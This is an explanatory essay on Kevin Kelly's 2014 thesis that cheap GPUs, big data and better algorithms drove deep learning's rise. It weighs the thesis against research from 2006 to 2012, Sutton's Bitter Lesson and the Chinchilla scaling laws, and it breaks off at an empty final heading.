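# Kevin Kelly's three breakthroughs thesis about the rise of deep learning

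## What Kelly claimed in 2014

The three breakthroughs thesis is Kevin Kelly's explanation of why artificial intelligence (AI) began to work well in the early 2010s, after nearly sixty years of slow progress. Kelly, an American technology writer who helped found the magazine Wired in 1993 and was its executive editor until 1999, published the thesis there on October 27, 2014. His article, "The Three Breakthroughs That Have Finally Unleashed AI on the World," credits the change to cheap parallel computation, big data and better algorithms. Kelly was mainly describing deep learning, in which a large network of simple computing units learns from examples, so programmers do not have to write rules for it.

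The article is a magazine feature that opens with a visit to IBM's laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, the home of Watson, which won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. The original Watson was about the size of a bedroom. By 2014 IBM was running several hundred copies on servers that customers reached over the internet. Kelly tested one copy's medical diagnosis by describing the symptoms of a disease he had once caught in India, and it put the correct answer, giardia, at the top of its list.

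Kelly concluded from such services that AI would become a utility. He expected it to be cheap, reliable and mostly out of sight, closer to Amazon's rented computing than to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He mainly compared AI to electricity. He predicted that people would "cognitize" whatever they had once electrified, and that start-ups would base their business plans on adding AI to existing products. Kelly acknowledged that researchers had been promising AI for decades and that the field had gone through an "AI winter," a period of poor results and scarce funding. He offered the three breakthroughs as the reason this time would be different.

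### Neural networks, training and chips

A neural network is a program loosely modeled on the connected cells of a brain. Its nodes are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, the middle layers pass numbers forward, and the last layer gives the answer, such as one score for "cat" and another for "dog." Each node multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant b, and applies a simple fixed function f to the total. For inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The graph of f cannot be a straight line, because then any stack of layers would be mathematically equivalent to a single layer.

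The weights and constants are the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Connecting every pixel in a 10,000-pixel picture to every node in a layer of 1,000 takes ten million weights.

Training begins with roughly random parameters and a set of examples. The network produces an answer for an example, and the program measures how wrong the answer is. Backpropagation then works backward from the output, layer by layer, to calculate how each parameter should change to reduce the error.

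A toy chain of two nodes, with no constants and no function f, shows the steps. The input is 2, the first weight is 0.5 and the second is 3, so the first node outputs 1 and the second outputs 3. If the right answer is 2, the squared error is 1, and it rises at a rate of 2 per unit of output. The second weight multiplies a signal of 1, so the error rises at a rate of 2 × 1 = 2 per unit of that weight. For the first weight, the calculation goes back through the second weight to the input, which gives a rate of 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. Subtracting a small fraction of each rate, say one hundredth, from its weight changes the weights to 0.38 and 2.98. The output falls to about 2.26, and the squared error drops from 1 to about 0.07. Real training repeats this over millions of examples and parameters.

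In supervised learning, every example comes with its correct answer. Andrew Ng, the Stanford researcher whose work with chips Kelly's article relies on, was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu by 2015. He told Harris (2015), in *Baidu’s chief scientist explains why computers won’t take over the world just yet*, that almost all the economic value of AI came from supervised learning.

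Training a neural network takes a lot of arithmetic, which researchers count in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it. (FLOPS, with a capital S, measures hardware speed in operations per second, as the white paper *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains.) A rough rule for simple layered networks is six FLOPs per parameter per example, made up of two to produce the answer and four for backpropagation. A network of 100 million parameters that goes through a million examples a hundred times therefore needs about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. That takes about ten weeks at ten billion operations a second, a reasonable round figure for an ordinary processor of the late 2000s, and about seventeen hours at a trillion a second. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety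 Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOPs in 2025, more than a billion times the total in this example.

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, can reach the faster figure. An ordinary processor has a few powerful cores that mostly work through their instructions in sequence, which suits varied jobs such as running an operating system. A GPU has hundreds or thousands of simpler units that apply the same operation to different numbers at once. This design suits neural networks because the nodes in a layer can compute their sums independently, although the layers must be computed in order.

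### The three breakthroughs as Kelly states them

Kelly begins his case for cheap parallel computation with the brain, where billions of neurons fire simultaneously. Recognizing a spoken word means relating all its sounds to one another, and recognizing an image means seeing each pixel in the context of the pixels around it. Until recently, Kelly writes, a typical processor could handle only one thing at a time. This is a simplification, since many already had several cores by the late 2000s. Video games needed chips that could recalculate millions of pixels many times a second, and by 2005 manufacturers were making so many of these chips, called GPUs, that prices had fallen sharply. In Kelly's account, Ng and a team at Stanford realized in 2009 that GPUs could run neural networks in parallel. A cluster of GPUs could do in one day the work on a network of 100 million parameters that had taken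 traditional processors several weeks. By 2014 Facebook was using neural networks on GPUs to identify users' friends in photographs.

On big data, Kelly argues that every intelligence needs teaching and that machines need more of it than people do. A child's brain has evolved to categorize things, but the child still needs about a dozen examples to tell cats from dogs. A chess program has to play at least a thousand games to become good. The training data came from digital records that people had accumulated for other reasons, including web cookies, self-tracking, decades of search results, and Wikipedia.

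Earlier in the article, Kelly uses Google to show how such records can train an AI. When someone types "Easter Bunny" into image search and clicks on the picture that looks most like one, the click labels the picture. Kelly puts Google's queries at 12.1 billion a day and concludes that Google was using search to improve its AI, while most people supposed it was using AI to improve search. His "big data" therefore includes both a large volume of data and something close to the correct answers that supervised learning needs, which users supplied for free.

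Kelly's third breakthrough was better algorithms. Neural networks date from the 1950s, but in his account computer scientists took decades to learn how to manage the vast number of possible combinations among millions of nodes. One advance was to stack the nodes in layers. In Kelly's example of recognizing a face, one group of nodes responds to an eye and passes that result up to the next level, which puts two eyes together, and a higher level relates the pair to a nose. Recognizing a face can take millions of nodes in stacks up to 15 levels high.

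Geoffrey Hinton, then at the University of Toronto, introduced the method in 2006. Kelly calls it a "key tweak" that mathematically optimized the results of each layer, so that learning built up faster as it moved through the stack. The tweak was layer-by-layer pretraining. Kelly adds that deep learning sped up enormously a few years later, when researchers moved it to GPUs. He does not mention backpropagation.

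### Three claims in one argument

Kelly never sets his reasoning out formally, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Useful neural networks are large, and large networks need a great many calculations at once.
2. Ordinary processors were too slow for this. GPUs were fast enough, and the games market had made them cheap.
3. Machines need far more examples than people do, and the internet supplied them.
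4. Large networks were unmanageable until researchers learned to stack layers and to train the stack well.
5. These changes came together in the years before 2014, and together they produced AI's sudden success.
6. The trends behind them will probably continue, so AI will keep improving.

This contains three claims that a reader could accept or reject separately. The first is an explanation of timing. If neural networks go back to the 1950s, the idea cannot by itself explain why success came some sixty years later, so something else must have been missing until then. The explanation holds only if each factor was scarce before the change and plentiful by the time it happened. Kelly dates the hardware (2005 and 2009) and the algorithm (2006), but for the data he gives only a general impression of a recent flood.

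Kelly also claims that the factors worked in combination, calling them a "perfect storm" and a convergence. This could mean that each was necessary for the breakthrough, or that each helped and more of one could have made up for less of another. Kelly does not say which he means. He comes closest when he describes deep learning as an essential component of all the AI systems of the day, though insufficient alone for complex logical thinking. But this describes only what the systems of 2014 contained, not whether other algorithms would have done as well with the same chips and data.

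Kelly also does not say how much each factor contributed. His only measure of improvement, the drop from several weeks to a day, is for the hardware. He gives no comparable figure for the extra data or Hinton's method. Years later, he came closer to a ranking in *Why Are LLMs Smart?*, an essay on his blog, The Technium, where he remarks in passing that neural networks had mainly lacked scale. Scale includes computation and data, so algorithms have a smaller role here than in the 2014 list.

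Kelly's last claim is a forecast that AI will keep improving as long as the three trends continue, and he saw no reason to think they would stop. The forecast does not follow from his explanation of deep learning's rise, because the three factors might have carried neural networks over a threshold and then brought smaller and smaller gains. It depends on a further premise, that more of the same inputs will keep producing more of the same result, which Kelly does not argue for.

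He attached several specific predictions to the general one:

- Ten more years of steadily improving algorithms, with a thousand times the data and a hundred times the computing resources, would give Google an AI without rival. By 2024 AI, and not search, would be its main product.
- An AI service gets smarter as more people use it and attracts more people as it gets smarter, so two or three large companies would come to dominate.
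- For the next ten years, 99 percent of the AI that people dealt with would consist of narrow specialists, such as a program that translates any language into any other and does little else.

Wladawsky-Berger (2014), a former IBM executive, endorsed the article's view of AI as a tool, although he described data, computing power and algorithms as already working together in Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997. David Brooks repeated the three causes without disputing them in *Our machine masters*, a New York Times column syndicated in Business Standard, and worried about the concentration of power that Kelly foresaw.

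### What the 2016 book added

Kelly reused the argument in "Cognifying," the second chapter of *The Inevitable* (2016), a book about twelve technological forces that he expected to shape the following decades. The extract that Kelly (2016) published as *Wired Magazine Co-Founder Talks Major Artificial Intelligence Breakthroughs* keeps the order, the dates, most of the sentences and the forecast that AI will improve while the trends last. At least one of the specific predictions seems to have changed, since Quotewise's *By 2026, Google's main product will not be search but AI* quotes Kelly giving a date two years later than the one in the article.

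The one substantial addition is a comparison from Ng, which Kelly includes under big data. Ng compares building AI to building a rocket ship, which needs a huge engine and a lot of fuel. The engine is the learning algorithms and the fuel is the data. The comparison leaves out computing hardware, the first item on Kelly's own list.

Ciencia en Canoa's *Why 'Deep Learning' Is a Mandate for Humans, Not Just Machines* (2015) reproduces an interview with the journalist Caleb Garling in which Ng began the comparison with the same words, then explained how the rocket can fail. With a large engine and very little fuel it never makes orbit, and with a tiny engine and plenty of fuel it never leaves the ground. In effect, he claimed that both ingredients are necessary and that neither can replace the other. Kelly's article leaves open whether this is so, and his book omits Ng's explanation, which would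 have answered the question.

Ng also varied what he meant by the engine. Speaking with Harris in September 2015, he used it to mean large computers. He credited much of the progress in machine learning to computing power and data, and said this was an unpopular opinion in academia. He also described an order that Kelly does not give, saying that over the previous decade there had been somewhat more data than machines could absorb, and that the machines had only recently been catching up.

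## Did the three breakthroughs do what Kelly says?

Kelly did not test his three causes against one another, but research from 2006 to 2012 allows a rough test. Several groups in those years had only one or two of the three, and their results give some idea of what each could do alone.

### Computation

Kelly's hardware example comes from Stanford. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng adapted neural networks to a GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 small cores. Their main difficulty was moving numbers on and off the card. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers took about 20 milliseconds, of which the arithmetic took only 0.5 percent. They therefore kept all the network's parameters in the card's memory throughout training and sent the examples over in large, infrequent batches. To compute the updates, groups of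 cores worked on different examples in parallel, and the cores within each group worked on different parts of the same example.

The card was 12.9 times faster than a dual-core processor on the smallest network, which had about 600,000 weights, and 72.6 times faster on the largest, which had 45 million. Bigger networks gained more because bigger tables kept more of the card's cores busy. On the largest network, a million examples took 29 minutes on the card and almost 35 hours on the processor.

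The result that Kelly quotes, 100 million parameters in about a day instead of several weeks, is for a different design, in which each node receives only a patch of the picture. On smaller networks of this design, the card was only about ten times faster. At that rate, a day's work on the card would take the processor about ten days, so "several weeks" seems too long. Even so, 100 million parameters was far more than the 1.6 to 3.8 million in earlier similar networks. Raina and colleagues expected the larger networks to perform better, but they measured only speed.

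Kelly also gets two facts wrong. The Stanford team used one graphics card, not a cluster. Ng's group built a GPU cluster only later, as Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) report in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*. Researchers had also run neural networks on GPUs before 2009, the year Kelly gives for the idea. Raina and colleagues cite a 2006 paper that did so, and Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) list two from 2005 in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*.

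Those early attempts brought modest speed-ups and were hard to program, because until 2007 programmers had to write every calculation as graphics operations. That year the chipmaker Nvidia released the first version of CUDA, a general-purpose programming system for its GPUs. Cheap chips had been on sale for a couple of years before most researchers could easily use them, and the later date fits the timing of the breakthrough better than Kelly's date of 2005. By 2009 Hinton's group was using CUDA for speech recognition. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, Hinton told a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia cards, then asked the company for a free one, and it refused.

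Large networks needed parallel computation, which either GPUs or many ordinary processors could provide. At Google, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012), in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, trained a network with a billion connections for three days on 16,000 ordinary processor cores in 1,000 machines. A year later, Coates and colleagues trained networks of a billion parameters in a couple of days on three machines with four GPUs each. GPUs brought the computation within the budget of a university laboratory, so Kelly's word "cheap" is accurate.

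### Data

The most important dataset of the period was ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li began in 2007 as a new professor at Princeton. Her previous collection had about 9,000 pictures in 101 categories. She now wanted to cover every kind of object that people commonly meet, and senior colleagues were skeptical, according to the Computer History Museum's *Fei-Fei Li Talks AI*. She took her categories from WordNet, a database of 140,000 English words, keeping the roughly 22,000 nouns that name countable things. According to Princeton University's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*, she aimed for about a thousand labeled images of each.

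Li's team found candidate pictures through image search and needed people to check them. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would take more than 18 years. The team instead used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and finished in two years. Three people looked at each of the 14 million images in the final set.

ImageNet attracted little attention when it came out in 2009, so Li started an annual contest on a subset with 1,000 categories. The winners in 2010 and 2011 both used support vector machines, an established method that separates classes by finding the boundary with the widest margin. By Li's account, the 2010 winner was only slightly better than existing work, and Understanding AI reports that the 2011 winner barely improved on it. Contestants had the images and GPUs were on sale in both years, but accuracy hardly improved,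 so large datasets were evidently not enough without a method that could use them.

In the talk *How to learn an object recognition system with millions of parameters*, Hinton described two systems that had GPUs but far fewer than a million labeled examples. Each learned about 100 million parameters in a few days and matched or beat the best results on its image collection. One collection had only five kinds of object, however, so this is weak evidence that large numbers of labels were unnecessary for recognizing thousands of kinds.

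ImageNet also differs from the data Kelly describes. Its pictures came from the web, but its labels came from paid workers rather than cookies, clicks or search logs. The Google experiment is closer to his account, since Ranzato and colleagues trained their network on 10 million unlabeled pictures from the internet. Parts of the network came to respond to human faces and to cats. The network still needed labels to name objects. After further training on ImageNet, it identified 15.8 percent of pictures correctly across 20,000 categories, against roughly 9 percent for the previous best system.

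A stronger claim for data comes from the scientist and entrepreneur Alexander Wissner-Gross. In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, he argues that the availability of good datasets, and not the invention of algorithms, has set the timing of AI breakthroughs. He compares six advances with the age of the algorithm and the dataset behind each:

| Advance | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
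|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's translation software, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| Watson at Jeopardy!, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| Google's object recognition, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 23 | 2 |

On average, the advances came about 18 years after the algorithms behind them were proposed and under three years after the datasets became available. Wissner-Gross concludes that useful algorithms have often already been published, but their value doesn't show until somebody assembles the right data.

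The comparison is less fair than it looks. He dates each algorithm from its first publication, although every system but Deep Blue used a later variant, and he dates some datasets from their latest update. Watson's documents came largely from Wikipedia and similar sites, which were much older than the one year listed in the table. Dating a dataset by its latest update will always make a developer who trains on the newest copy seem to have been waiting for it. He also leaves out hardware, which could have been just as recent, and six examples picked after the event cannot establish a rule. A weaker claim does fit ImageNet. The basic algorithm was about two decades old by 2012, so its invention cannot explain why the breakthrough came that year.

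Kelly also claimed that deep learning was an essential component of every AI of the day, including Watson. The Watson that became famous by winning in 2011 is a poor example of a deep learning success. In his entry for Watson, Wissner-Gross attributes that victory to a variant of "mixture of experts," a method from about 1991 that combines the answers of several specialized models and gives more weight to those that suit the question. Kelly was writing about the Watson of 2014, which IBM had been rebuilding, so he may have been right about some of its newer services.

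### Algorithms

Kelly credits two advances in algorithms, the stacking of nodes in layers and Hinton's 2006 method. The first was decades old by then. Hinton and two colleagues popularized backpropagation for networks with several layers in 1986, and by the mid-1990s banks were processing checks with such networks built by the computer scientist Yann LeCun.

Very deep stacks were harder to train. To find the correction for an early weight, backpropagation multiplies together the weights of all the later layers and the slopes of their functions f. The slope of a common S-shaped function is at most a quarter. If the weights are near 1, ten layers shrink the correction by a factor of at least 4¹⁰, about a million, so the first layers hardly learn.

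Layer-by-layer pretraining avoids sending a signal through the whole stack until the end. It treats each pair of neighboring layers as a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small network whose nodes switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on the weights. Training then goes as follows:

1. Feed in an example x without a label. Each node j in the upper layer switches on with probability σ(bⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
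2. Use the same weights in the other direction to reconstruct the example from the upper layer, then compute the upper layer again from the reconstruction.
3. Change each weight by a small multiple of ⟨xᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨xᵢhⱼ⟩sample. The first term is how often input i and upper node j are on together for real examples, and the second is how often they are for reconstructions. This makes the reconstructions more like the real thing.
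4. Once the layer has learned, freeze it and use its outputs as the examples for the next layer.

Backpropagation with labeled examples can then adjust the finished stack, starting from weights that already respond to patterns in the data. According to lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, Hinton's 2006 result was that backpropagation works if the initial weights are well chosen.

By 2010 it was clear that deep networks could also be trained from ordinary random weights. Cireşan and colleagues used backpropagation alone to train five plain networks, with two to nine hidden layers and up to 12 million parameters, on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. Before every pass through the data, their program rotated, stretched and warped the digits, partly to imitate the wobble of a writer's hand, so a network rarely saw the same image twice. A GTX 280, the same graphics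 card model the Stanford team had used, made training about 40 times faster. The best network misread 35 of 10,000 test digits, an error of 0.35 percent. The previous record, 0.39 percent, came from a network pretrained layer by layer. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues then reached 0.31 percent by combining several networks, in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011).

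The 2010 result shows that a deep network could manage without layer-by-layer pretraining, though the margin of four digits in 10,000 is too small to show that pretraining was harmful. Few people could have found this out earlier, because the best network took almost five days to train on the GPU and would have taken about six months at a fortieth of the speed. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms. Their record is also a counterexample to Wissner-Gross, since MNIST was 12 years old and CUDA only three.

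Recognizing objects in photographs is much harder than recognizing small gray digits, so AlexNet is the more important case. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes this network, with which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won the ImageNet contest in 2012. They did not use layer-by-layer pretraining, even though Hinton had invented it. AlexNet was a convolutional network, the type that LeCun had used for checks. Such a network slides small sets of weights across the picture, so that each set can detect a feature anywhere. According to Understanding AI, AlexNet differed little in design from LeCun's networks of the 1990s. The network that LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, and AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million.

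A network a thousand times larger did need some newer techniques. One was the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces the S-shaped function with f(x) = max(0, x). An S-shaped function flattens out at both ends, where the training signal almost disappears, while a ReLU keeps a constant slope for every positive input. In one test, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached the same training error six times faster than one with S-shaped functions. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that they could not have experimented with such large networks without ReLUs.

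Another was dropout, which switches off each node in certain layers with a probability of one half each time a training example passes through. Because no node can depend on another being active, the network is less likely to overfit, which means learning peculiarities of its training pictures that don't carry over to new ones. Dropout roughly doubled the training time, but AlexNet overfitted substantially without it. So Kelly was right that the breakthrough needed better algorithms, although the one he named was not among them.

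The best argument for Hinton's method is that it kept research on deep networks going. In *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton delivers Nobel lecture alongside co-laureate*, the University of Toronto calls restricted Boltzmann machines pivotal in training deep networks. Hinton has compared them to an enzyme, which gets a reaction over a barrier but isn't necessarily part of the final product. The argument is plausible, since Raina and colleagues turned to GPUs partly because his method was so slow, but it is hard to test. According to University of Waterloo slides, Hinton listed four problems with the work of earlier decades: labeled datasets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times too slow, initial weights were badly chosen, and the activation function was wrong. Layer-by-layer pretraining addressed the problem of initial weights.

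The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried a more controlled comparison in 2022. He rebuilt a network that LeCun had published in 1989, with 9,760 parameters and 7,291 training images, and then added modern techniques without making the network larger or collecting more images. The original had taken three days to train on a workstation, and the copy took about 90 seconds on a laptop. LeCun's digits were lost, so Karpathy substituted shrunken ones from MNIST. These are the mistakes on 2,007 test digits as he added one change after another:

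| Network | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 82 |
| With a modern measure of error | 87 |
| With a newer method of adjusting the weights | 72 |
| With images shifted by up to a pixel, and longer training | 43 |
| With dropout and ReLUs, and still longer training | 32 |
| With about seven times as many training images | 24 |

Three decades of better technique cut the mistakes by about 60 percent with the same images and network size. More than half of that gain came from shifting the images, which in effect creates more data and required more passes through the training set. In all, the improved version took nearly four times as much training, or almost 12 days on the 1989 workstation. Giving the old network the larger training set, with no other changes, cut the mistakes from 82 to 54. Karpathy soon ran out of useful techniques to add, and he thought that further progress would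 need a bigger network and therefore a more powerful computer. The experiment covers only one small task, but new algorithms clearly helped there without removing the need for scale.

### AlexNet

In the 2012 contest, AlexNet's five best guesses left out the right label for 15.3 percent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The network had trained on 1.2 million labeled images for five to six days, using two gaming GPUs. Both the chips and the data limited its size. A single card did not have enough memory, so Krizhevsky and colleagues split the network across two. The 1.2 million pictures were too few for 60 million parameters, so they also trained on random crops and mirror images, which multiplied the training set by 2,048, though the copies were very similar. Without these, they write, they would have had to use a much smaller network.

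The ingredients could therefore partly replace one another. Computation could enlarge a dataset, and dropout could make up for some of the images that the team lacked. But Understanding AI argues that LeCun could not have trained a network of AlexNet's size in the early 1990s, because no chip was fast enough and collecting the images would have been hugely expensive. The contests of 2010 and 2011 suggest that images alone would not have been enough. This supports Kelly's account of a convergence, at least for image recognition.

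Li has described the event in nearly the same terms. In an interview twelve years after the contest, she said that "three fundamental elements of modern AI converged for the first time." Her elements were neural networks, big data in the form of ImageNet, and GPU computing. The last two match Kelly's, but she names neural networks in general instead of better algorithms. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that all their experiments suggested the results would improve if they simply waited for faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

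## How the bitter lesson and scaling laws differ from Kelly's account

After AlexNet, many researchers came to see more computation as the main source of progress in AI generally, not only in image recognition. The best-known argument for this view is a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error from rewards.

### Sutton's argument

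Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws his conclusion from seventy years of AI research. The argument has four steps:

1. The cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, so in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more of it becomes available.
2. Most researchers work as if the amount were fixed. In that case, one of the few ways to improve a system is to build in what people already know about the problem.
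3. Built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. In the long run it stops bringing gains and can even hold a system back, partly because it tends to complicate a method and make it harder to scale up.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from general methods that can use almost any amount of computation. Sutton names two, search and learning.

The lesson is bitter because researchers prefer the losing approach, which is to build human knowledge into their systems. Deep Blue won at chess in 1997 through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. About twenty years later, programs won at Go by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods that did much more computation beat systems that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

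Sutton argues about which methods win, while Kelly was explaining why one method succeeded when it did. The cost of computation had been falling for decades, so that trend alone cannot explain why neural networks took off around 2012 rather than ten years earlier. Kelly's explanation requires a change shortly before the breakthrough, whereas Sutton's relies only on a long-run trend and gives no dates. In a reply to Sutton's essay, the physicist Michael Nielsen complains that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. He guesses that AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself chess from the rules alone, would have lost badly to Deep Blue if someone had tried its approach in 1997.

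Data and algorithms also have smaller roles in Sutton's essay than in Kelly's thesis. Sutton mentions huge training sets only in passing, as something that learning uses along with computation, and a program that learns by playing against itself needs no human examples. His argument still requires algorithms to put the computation to use, but he wants them to be general. Dropout and ReLUs are general in this sense because neither contains knowledge about specific things such as cats or dogs.

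### Did human knowledge just move elsewhere?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied about a week later, in *A Better Lesson*, that successful AI still depends on human ingenuity, only applied in different places. People designed convolutional networks to recognize an object wherever it appears in a picture, and a network would require many orders of magnitude more computation to learn this from examples. People also choose each network's design and training method, and label the data with what they want it to learn. Brooks counts all of this as building in human knowledge. ImageNet, which took two years of paid labeling, is a good example.

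Brooks is right that people still do a great deal of the work, but Sutton can accept that because he objects to building in people's own ideas of how to solve the problem. He accepts that modern vision networks use convolution and some related assumptions. A label identifies a picture as containing a cat, but the network still has to learn how to recognize one.

Sutton's chess example is less clear-cut than he makes it sound. Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second, but Nielsen notes that it judged them by about 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge. One of these, about rooks and pawns, was critical in the second game of the 1997 match. This still fits the third step of Sutton's argument, in which knowledge can help for a time.

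Physics provides a harder case for Sutton, who lists symmetries among the things researchers should not build in. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites a study by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh of networks that calculate the forces between atoms, in which networks with built-in symmetries kept their advantage as scale grew. According to the third step, the advantage should have faded. The DeepMind researcher Danilo Rezende, whom Nielsen quotes, suggested that the lesson applies more where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. That seems right, since a chess player's rule of thumb is an approximation, whereas rotating a molecule rotates the forces on its atoms by exactly the same amount.

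Brooks also warned that chips were improving more slowly and that training was becoming too expensive for universities. The chip trend has held up better than he feared. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computation a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. His warning about expense was stronger, since the paper also estimates that investment in computing hardware grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year over the last decade.

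### Sutton on language models

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Supporters of ever larger language models have used Sutton's essay to justify them, but Sutton himself has doubts. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the question in *Richard Sutton* in September 2025, Sutton agreed that these models use massive computation. But he said they also build in a lot of human knowledge and may run out of data when they reach the limits of the internet. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the losing approach of relying on human knowledge.

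Patel asked why developers could not start with a language model and add learning from experience. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge did not have to be bad in principle, but that in practice it always had been, because people get locked into that approach.

Results in mathematics and programming favor Patel so far. He cited a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Genewein and colleagues list much more advanced results for 2026, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Sutton had told Patel that mathematics is a special case, because working out the consequences of assumptions differs from learning how the physical world behaves. These results therefore do not test his prediction about learning from the world, although they make it hard to call language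 models a dead end in general.

### Scaling laws

Sutton's essay makes no numerical predictions. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's error from its size, training data and training compute. For language models, the measure of error is the loss. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. A probability of 100 percent gives a loss of 0, and a probability of 13.5 percent gives about 2. Researchers average this loss over a large amount of text.

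For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Most were transformers, the design behind today's large language models. The loss fell smoothly as parameters, data or compute increased, as long as the other two were not limiting factors. With plenty of data, doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 2⁻⁰·⁰⁷⁶, or about 0.95. The shape of the network mattered much less. Changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly.

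Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should put most of any extra computation into larger models. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found instead that model size and data should grow in equal proportion (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022).

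Hoffmann and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run, which reduces the loss further. Kaplan's group used the same schedule for every run, so when they measured the loss partway through, the rate was still too high. This made training on less data look less effective than it was. Kaplan's group also used much smaller models, many with fewer than 100 million parameters.

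Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to the final loss L:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can always guess the next word. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from limited training data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. Training compute is about 6ND FLOPs, because each token counts as one example and each example takes about six FLOPs per parameter, as in a simple network.

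The formula can be applied to two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla. Gopher was a large network trained on relatively little text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a smaller network, on more text with about the same amount of compute.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens, D | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute, 6ND | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOPs | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs |
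| Loss from limited size, A/Nᵃ | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from limited data, B/Dᵇ | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss, L | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla has the lower predicted loss, although it is a quarter of Gopher's size. Training it on 1.2 trillion tokens would make the compute equal and still give a predicted loss of 1.94, so its slightly larger compute does not explain the difference. The actual Chinchilla model also did better on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, scoring 67.6 percent to Gopher's 60.0 percent.

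The published constants are somewhat off. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original data points from a chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program stopped too early and that rounding made the errors worse. Their constants give losses of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a smaller gap than the original constants give, but in the same direction. They also imply a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which is what Chinchilla used, whereas the original constants imply about 70.

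Either set of constants shows why data and computation are linked inputs rather than the separate causes Kelly's list suggests. With 300 billion tokens, enlarging Gopher could have lowered its loss by at most about 0.05, however much computation DeepMind spent. More data would have helped more, but processing it also takes computation, because D is part of 6ND. Kelly's figures for Google's future are 100 times the computation and 1,000 times the data. If all of it went into one model that read the data once, the model would have to be ten times smaller than before. Hoffmann and colleagues would use 100 times the computation for about ten times the parameters and ten times the data. Kelly made no arithmetical mistake, since he was writing about Google's total resources, but he treated data and computation as if they could grow independently.

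Algorithms affect the formula only indirectly, because a better design or training method would change the constants. Much of Chinchilla's advantage came from a better method, which divided up roughly the same amount of computation in a new way.

Scaling laws do not explain why deep learning succeeded when it did, but they support the premise behind Kelly's forecast, that more of the same inputs will keep producing improvement. They also show that each further improvement in loss takes more of those inputs than the last.

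### The scaling hypothesis

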